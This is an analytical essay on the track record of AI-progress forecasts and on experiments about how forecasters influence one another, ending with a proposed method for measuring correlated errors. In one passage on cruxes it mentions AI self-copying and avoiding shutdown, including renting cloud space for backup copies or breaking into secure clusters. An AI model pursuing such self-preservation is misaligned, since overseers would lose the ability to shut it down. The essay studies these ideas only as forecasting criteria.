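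Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

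On these 38 questions, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, so much of the participants' error must have been individual rather than shared.

### Contests and surveys from before the boom

Forecasters were already underestimating test scores before the XPT, but they did not underestimate everything about AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where each answer fell within the range the Metaculus crowd had predicted. Overall, the answers were spread evenly from the bottom of the crowd's ranges to the top, as they would be if the crowd had no bias.

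That even spread hid two opposite errors. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance. In the simple model of errors, the shared bias is about zero, but there is also a shared error that changes sign from one kind of question to another.

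Prieto doubted that the overestimates revealed much about AI. Some questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines don't have the graphics chips that AI uses. Others concerned the number of new papers in a six-month period, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor. Its average score was 0.70, compared with Metaculus's average of 2.17 across all its numerical questions. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. Questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, a range in which adding people improves accuracy very little if their errors are even moderately correlated. The result would be expected if the forecasters shared a fair amount of error, although 69 questions are too few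 to rule out a modest benefit from larger crowds.

An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew its forecasters from the site's best performers and from AI safety experts. Of the early evidence, it comes closest to testing the community's forecasts. Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction on the 34 questions that had resolved, but there were too few to break down by subject.

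Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a contest to predict benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that AI's score on MATH was so high that the forecasters had considered it very unlikely. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came closest. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Lifland, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, made the same mistake as the outsiders in 2022 and also predicted too low.

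Machine learning researchers have a more mixed record. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened about six years later and judged that, on the whole, they had got the pace "just right". When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay, but it could do so within months.

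### Readers of AI Digest

AI Digest's survey about 2025 is a closer test of the community itself. AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are common in AI safety, but many people outside effective altruism hold them too.

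| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
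| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advances the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The respondents predicted test scores well but were much worse at predicting money and public opinion. Five of the seven errors are negative, but two of those are tiny, so the errors are not strong evidence of a general bias towards fast or slow progress.

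The median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the result partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The news moved most of the group at once, and the two errors partly offset each other in the final median.

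Part of the error on revenue came from the survey. AI Digest had told respondents that the three companies were earning $4.7 billion a year, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion. The median respondent predicted growth by a factor of 3.4, and the same growth from the newer figure would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The respondents had all read the same question, so they could share this part of the error without having friends or funders in common. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, which hardly anyone foresaw.

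Several respondents also wrongly expected AI companies to hold back high scores on Cybench, reasoning that publishing them would invite scrutiny of the models' ability to attack computers. On a related question, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many had reasoned that AI was unlikely to help experts invent new threats, but OpenAI's rule also covered useful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake, so the underestimate wasn't limited to AI Digest's readers.

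Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified contained it, so these ranges were slightly too wide. For revenue, only 58% did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted higher scores on FrontierMath than those who expected it later. But across all the AI research benchmarks, the two groups predicted the next year's results about equally well. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The similar accuracy would make sense if many respondents disagreed, as Lifland and Erdil do, about how much a high score means.

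This record can't be fairly compared with the XPT's to judge whether AI Digest's readers are better forecasters than superforecasters. The readers were forecasting about one year ahead, most of them knew about o3, and they already had two years' experience of ChatGPT. The XPT's participants were forecasting almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed. AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which should show whether its readers' good results on benchmarks were a fluke.

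### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon makes it possible to compare insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of nearly the same quantity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that shows how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, which gets more publicity. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 80% horizon was 25 minutes and the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

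In the survey that included the AGI question, FRI also asked its LEAP panel what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. FRI reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

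The experts' forecast implies a doubling time, which can be worked out as follows:

8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months

The time horizon METR measures had historically doubled every seven months, but it had been doubling faster since 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. So the LEAP panel's median forecasts look much like those of people who expected the recent speed-up to fade. Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted six hours.

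METR's latest measurements came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The article does not give the success rate for that horizon. If it is 80%, the horizon is more than ten times as long as the panel forecast. If it is 50%, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which is still twice what the panel expected. Some of the increase may reflect the longer tasks that METR added to its suite in November.

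Errors in METR's method are unlikely to explain why these forecasts were wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The panel knew the starting value but misjudged growth, which is less sensitive to such errors.

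Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. By November 2026, AI's horizon was either close to eight hours or well beyond it, depending on the success rate used. Superforecasters were therefore the least wrong of the three groups. Experts had been closer on AI in the XPT, so the order of accuracy between these groups doesn't seem to be fixed.

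Insiders also underestimated progress in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The November result was a work week, or about 40 hours, which is at or above the top of Cotra's range. In March, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours, which will probably prove too high if a work week is the 50% horizon.

### The year insiders expected too much

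In 2025 some insiders had made the opposite error. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. The actual figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, for GPT-5. Very fast progress was a possibility rather than Greenblatt's central forecast, but few outsiders were even discussing it.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by tdo, LessWrong users compared the scenario with the news as it came out. One noted that the steepest curve published with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's best figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best models were at about 75%. AI Digest's respondents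 also overestimated progress on that benchmark.

*AI 2027* was too early about coding scores in 2025 but too late about revenue and research speed in 2026. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's research pace, as METR measured it, doubled several months earlier than in the scenario. Errors in both directions are hard to explain by a fixed habit of predicting early dates, but they are still compatible with correlated errors, because the members of the small team that wrote the scenario shared its numbers and so were wrong together.

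### Todd's comparison of the groups

The forecasts behind Todd's ranking of superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders give an idea of how large the misses were.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
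| Most LEAP panelists | Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. In 2026 a single model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist underestimated progress by more.

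Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the survey in December 2024, and their median date was about 28 years too late. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it. The sceptic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

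Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Todd also misread how scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains on a test can be a sign of very large ones later. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved afterward.

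The conclusion that company leaders were slightly too optimistic is the least certain part of the ranking. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This is based on their public statements rather than their answers to a fixed list of questions, and a chief executive's striking successes are easier to remember than vague claims. Company leaders also see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to launch, which gives them an advantage over superforecasters that has little to do with judgement.

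Todd's own errors went in both directions. Todd's forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### A surprise that nearly everyone shared

Superforecasters, the public, machine learning researchers and several prominent effective altruists all expected too little of AI in 2026, probably because progress sped up around 2024 and most people gave too much weight to the earlier, slower trend. Effective altruists' funders and the habits of LessWrong can't be the main cause, since the same error appears in all these groups.

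The size of the errors seems to differ between communities. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow an unusually direct comparison. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP the following August and predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was still above most of the panel. AI Digest's respondents had less information and gave a higher forecast for a date a year earlier, and they were right. But this is only one question, and the announcement of o3 strongly influenced their answer.

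Insiders may have done better because they know the evidence, or because they tend to guess high and progress happened to be rapid. The XPT's experts also guessed high about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. A year in which AI stagnated would help distinguish between the two explanations, but there hasn't been one since these contests began. The closest case is 2025, when progress was fast but fell short of the forecasts in *AI 2027*, and insiders erred by predicting too much progress rather than too little.

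When an outcome surprises every group, adding outsiders' forecasts to the experts' also helps less. An equal average of the XPT's two groups would have put the chance of an olympiad gold by 2025 at about 5.5%, a worse forecast than the experts' own 8.6%.

### Test scores and ordinary work

Most of the underestimates concern tests that a computer can mark. Forecasters may not have underestimated AI's performance in ordinary jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated the best model's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which implies that AI could reliably do workplace tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.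 The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the same models in both settings. For the horizons in *AI 2027*, they were 111 and 114.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam's 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's capabilities index, not a METR measurement. Real workloads also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, a model could never reach 80% success, and its time horizon would be zero however capable it was. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Still, a gap of this size would be surprising if METR's tasks were a fair sample of office work.

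METR has never presented them as one. Its tasks have clear criteria for success, and the human times come from people with little background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

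A forecaster can therefore underestimate next year's benchmark score and still predict AGI too early. LEAP's experts underestimated METR's figure even if Naam is right, because that figure is what they were asked to predict. Converting it into a date for AGI requires a further assumption about real work. That assumption could be wrong in a way peculiar to the community, since insiders rely on METR more than most people do. Revenue is the best evidence against such an error, because customers pay for AI that helps them with actual work. The revenue forecasts from AI Digest's readers, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* were all too low.

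### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long run

FRI tested whether XPT participants who were more accurate about near-term events also differed in their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. It divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others, and all the correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were close to zero.

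This result does not establish that forecasting accuracy and beliefs about extinction are unrelated. The participants were so similar in accuracy that a link would have been hard to detect, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Correctly predicting the price of hydrogen does not show skill at forecasting AI. But the result does rule out the simple argument, which some people on both sides would like to make, that a good record on short-term questions settles who is right about extinction. AI Digest's survey doesn't help settle who is right about timelines either, since people with short and long timelines predicted the benchmarks about equally well.

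Some of the XPT's longer-term questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

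## Experiments in which opposed forecasters exchange arguments

Forecasters who talk to each other might spread knowledge or might only come to agree. It is hard to tell which from past forecasts, because nobody randomly assigned who talked to whom. Psychologists and network scientists have run controlled experiments on ordinary guessing questions. FRI has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and asked them to exchange arguments.

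### Guessing with and without other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues split 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat alone and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. They answered each question five times, and their pay depended only on accuracy. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' guesses on two of the questions, the group's average guess on another two, and everyone's guesses on the last two.

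In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, seeing others' guesses brought students' own guesses much closer together without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined guess. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Students who saw others' guesses grew more confident than those who didn't, and Lorenz and colleagues warn that a decision-maker could mistake such a narrow range for certainty.

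After the exchange, the average of the 12 students' guesses was about as accurate as before, even though there was less disagreement to cancel out. The students' own errors must therefore have shrunk, which justified some of their extra confidence. The exchange mainly helped anyone who relied on a single student's guess instead of the average.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested 1,360 people in groups of 40. Participants guessed quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and could revise each guess twice. In 13 groups, everyone saw the average guess of four other people. In another 13, 39 people saw only the guess of one randomly chosen person, who saw the average of the other 39. In eight control groups, participants saw no one else's guesses. The table gives the error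 of each group's average guess, in standard deviations of people's first guesses.

| What people saw | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person whose guess pulled the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person whose guess pulled the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the groups without a centre, the spread of guesses fell by 43%, as it had in Zurich, but the average guess also became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first guesses were worse tended to revise them more, even after accounting for how far those guesses were from the ones they saw. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 80 and 60. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the new guesses are 85, 80 and 75, and the average is still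 80. If the person who guessed 100 doesn't revise but the other two do, the guesses become 100, 80 and 75, and the average rises to 85.

In the star groups, the central person pulled the others towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27. The split was nearly even because people's accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted their accuracy on another.

A dominant individual can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, since all their members had equal access to each other's guesses. But the two results differ less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues mention that the collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, and a gain of 0.08 standard deviations like the one Becker and colleagues measured would be easy to miss in a smaller study.

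The type of question also seems to matter. Six of the groups without a centre estimated counts or prices, much as the Zurich students did, and the error of their average fell by only about 0.04. The seven groups that estimated percentages improved by 0.10. Counts have no upper limit, so a few enormous guesses can distort the average that everybody sees. The Zurich students' first guesses for the number of murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198. (Lorenz and colleagues avoided this distortion in their own scoring by averaging on a logarithmic scale, which gave 174.)

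*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed both experiments and two others, with 2,885 participants in all. When a few wild guesses distort the average, giving one random person extra influence tends to help, because that person probably isn't one of the wild guessers. Equal influence works better when the guesses are more evenly spread. The reanalysis assumes that influence is always more concentrated after a group communicates, which is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it in each group.

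Influence among AI forecasters is concentrated in a few people, such as Cotra, who have mostly earned it by publishing long arguments. Almaatouq and colleagues expect concentrated influence to do more good if the most influential people are more accurate than the rest, and more harm if they are less accurate. It would be useful to know whether the most influential AI forecasters also have the best track records.

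Conversation within a like-minded group can also improve accuracy. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* describes an experiment in which people exchanged answers with others who shared their politics. Their factual beliefs became more accurate, and the two political sides moved closer together. This is evidence against assuming that a close community can only reinforce its own mistakes, though the participants had reasons to be accurate that people arguing in public may lack.

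These experiments mostly involve numbers alone, whereas forecasters also exchange reasons. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising because earlier research found that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

### Four stages of persuasion

The XPT tested arguments on a much larger scale in 2022. Its superforecasters and experts deliberated in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

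*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between superforecasters and experts after months of debate and millions of words, with the largest disagreements about AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that in the final forecasts the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. Among other requirements, the system had to pass a two-hour test of imitating a human. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 45.5%. Fewer than 35 superforecasters and fewer than 25 experts answered each question, so the medians are rough.

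The teams' write-ups show that the superforecasters' dates were still not always independent of the community that critics worry about. One team considered the forecasts of Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community among the stronger arguments for early dates, and suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question so thoroughly. Others on the same team answered that AI had attracted overoptimistic predictions for about 75 years.

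The failure to converge is puzzling in theory. Two people who start with the same beliefs, know each other's forecasts and trust each other to reason well should end up agreeing. The XPT's participants had no such shared starting point, and neither side had an obvious reason to defer. (The two later proved about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute found.)

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

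In 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI. The study included 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people, who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design or carry out together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended.

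Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute published these median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
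| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will surpass human cognition in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The very bad outcomes included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One Forecasting Research Institute reader objected that focusing on extinction could be misleading, because they thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

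The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming this century but disagreed about what would happen next, and especially how soon. The sceptics expected people to stay in charge about four centuries longer than the concerned participants did. They also thought it would be harder for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better to the danger.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would most change their minds about the catastrophe. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

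Learning the answer to a crux can narrow the gap between two sides' forecasts on average only if the sides give different chances to the possible answers. People who update properly should expect any rises and falls in their own forecasts to balance out, because otherwise they should already have changed their minds. Suppose a concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. The concerned person thinks AI has a 40% chance of showing certain dangerous abilities by 2030, and would move to 34% if it does and 19% if it doesn't. The sceptic gives those abilities a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if they appear and 0.5% if they don't. The gap is now 24 points, and will become 28.5 if AI shows the abilities and 18.5 if it doesn't. An onlooker who gives the abilities a 25% chance would expect a gap of 21 points on average. If both sides had given the abilities the same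 chance, they would have expected the gap to stay at 24 on average.

Even a good crux is hard to define. The same reader asked what "avoiding being deactivated" meant in the METR question. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies so that a backup copy can take over, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two sides that had agreed to be bound by the result could still argue over whether the condition had been met.

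The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either side, so better forecasts of test scores would not have resolved most of this disagreement.

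### Worldviews or unsettled evidence

FRI found moderate evidence against the simplest explanation, that the two sides had not listened to each other. Participants spent a long time on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Two other explanations remain, and they have different implications for whether debate can correct a community's errors.

Perhaps the participants' worldviews were too firm for argument to shift. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans spread. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, and another 40 hours of such arguments will not persuade someone who distrusts them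 in general.

Alternatively, both sides may have been reasoning properly from different starting points, with too little evidence to bring them to agreement. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Very little that happens before 2030 could be that informative. Even good evidence can widen the gap. If both sides saw something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming, the sceptic should go from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned person from 20% to 71%.

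The second explanation fits the small effect of the cruxes better and doesn't require anyone to be stubborn. But it doesn't explain why the participants had such different starting points, which may well be products of their worldviews. Stubbornness can be tested for, because the participants predicted how much they would change their forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. If the events happen and they change their forecasts by about that much, they were open to evidence all along. Finding reasons not to would suggest that their worldviews were firmer than they thought. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised data and code, so outsiders can at least check what each group committed itself to.

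This outcome was not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. However, all 13 projects were completed, and projects that broke down may have gone much worse.

### What 22 people can't show

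FRI's project had no control group. Eleven concerned people who spent the same eight weeks without meeting a sceptic might also have dropped from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said that policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, which they could have learned from the news without taking part. People chosen for extreme views also tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again, even if nobody argues with them. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth highest, so one or two people could account for much of the change.

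FRI's choice of participants also limits the conclusions. It wanted people who disagreed strongly, so anyone who had already changed their mind after hearing the other side would have been less likely to qualify. The study therefore can't show how often argument changes minds among AI forecasters in general. FRI suspects that personality may matter too, since the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, but this is only a guess because the groups were so small and recruited so differently.

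### Disagreement between camps and errors within them

A lasting gap between two camps is compatible with any correlation of errors inside them, so their failure to converge does not show that each camp thinks as a bloc. Suppose all 11 members of a camp share a bias that makes their forecasts too high by the same amount on every question, while their other errors are independent. The camp will always disagree with its opponents, but the correlation between its members' errors is zero and its effective number of forecasters is 11. If the members' errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 1.2. The gap between the camps' averages could be the same in both cases, and distinguishing them would require scores on many questions.

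FRI found that, for both groups, one highly informative crux was whether participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk. FRI thinks this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because if people whose reasoning you respect have changed their minds, they have probably learned something. Either way, forecasters who change their minds when their peers do will move together, and if the first to move has misread the evidence, the others will make the same mistake. However, participants only said what they would do, and FRI has not yet observed them doing it.

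Camps that keep disagreeing can still make correlated errors. The XPT's superforecasters and experts argued for months and stayed far apart on AI, but both groups were surprised when AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

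## How to measure whether forecasters' errors are correlated

A group that already runs a forecasting panel could test whether the members of a camp make the same mistakes. It would need about 100 forecasters and two or three years of questions about AI that resolve within months.

### What to record before the outcomes

About half the forecasters should come from organisations linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community, and half from elsewhere. Each half needs a similar mix of professions. If one half were mostly AI safety researchers and the other mostly bank economists, any difference between them could be due to occupation instead of community.

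Before any question resolves, the organisers should record each forecaster's past and present employers, funders, city and main sources of data, and the people they defer to. They should also set the rule for assigning forecasters to communities by then, because someone choosing it afterwards could group together people who happened to make the same mistakes.

Each forecast needs a time stamp and should stay private until the question closes. Forecasters would give both an independent impression and an all-things-considered forecast. If errors are more alike in the all-things-considered forecasts, deference is probably part of the reason.

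The analysis should compare forecasts from the same date, because someone who answers in June knows things that nobody knew in March. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used each forecast as it stood 30 days before the answer was known. They compared groups that typically had 50 to 120 forecasters per question, on 87 to 191 questions. A study of AI forecasters should aim for about 200 questions, since many of them will overlap.

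### One scale for all the errors

A miss of five points on a benchmark can't be averaged with a miss of $5 billion or five months. The first step is to sign the errors so that a positive error always means the forecaster expected more progress than occurred. The error is then the forecast minus the outcome for test scores and revenue, and the outcome minus the forecast for dates.

Revenue errors make more sense as ratios. Someone who forecasts $10 billion when actual revenue is $20 billion has made the same mistake as someone who forecasts $20 billion when it is $40 billion.

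The organisers would then divide each error by the typical error of a simple trend extrapolation for that kind of question, so that the most volatile quantities don't dominate. They should calculate this typical error from older data, because dividing by the panel's own errors would shrink the biggest surprises to the size of the smallest.

### A worked example

This table gives invented errors for three forecasters from community A and three from community B on four questions. The errors are scaled so that a trend extrapolation typically misses by 10.

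| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −5 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A2 | −3 | −4 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| A3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B1 | −7 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| B2 | −6 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| B3 | −5 | −5 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| All six | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

**Constant bias.** The six forecasters underestimated progress by 2 units on average, with a bias of −1 in community A and −3 in community B. Subtracting each forecaster's average error from each of their errors leaves only the part that varies between questions.

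**Common error.** The panel's average errors are now −2, −2, +2 and +2. Something about the first two questions made forecasters in both communities underestimate the outcomes more than they usually do.

**Community error.** Community A's average errors are now −1, −3, +3 and +1, which differ from the panel's by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Community B's differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

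**Correlations.** The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the average product of those errors, after subtracting each person's own average. For A1 the remaining errors are 1, −4, 2 and 1, and for A2 they are −2, −3, 3 and 2. The products are −2, 12, 6 and 2, so the covariance is 18/4, or 4.5. Over the whole table, the average variance is 6, the average covariance is 4.5 for pairs in the same community, and it is 3 for pairs from different communities. The variance therefore splits into three parts:

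common error = 3

extra error shared inside a community = 4.5 − 3 = 1.5

personal error = 6 − 4.5 = 1.5

Dividing the covariances by the variance gives a correlation of 0.75 within communities and 0.5 between them.

**Shuffling the labels.** The extra 1.5 might be luck. There are ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and the real division gives the largest difference between the two covariances. The next largest is 0.4. If the labels were unrelated to the errors, the real division would still rank first one time in ten. This is weak evidence, but it is the strongest this test can give with six people. Ten people in each community would allow 92,378 divisions. In a real study, the organisers should swap labels only between people in the same profession.

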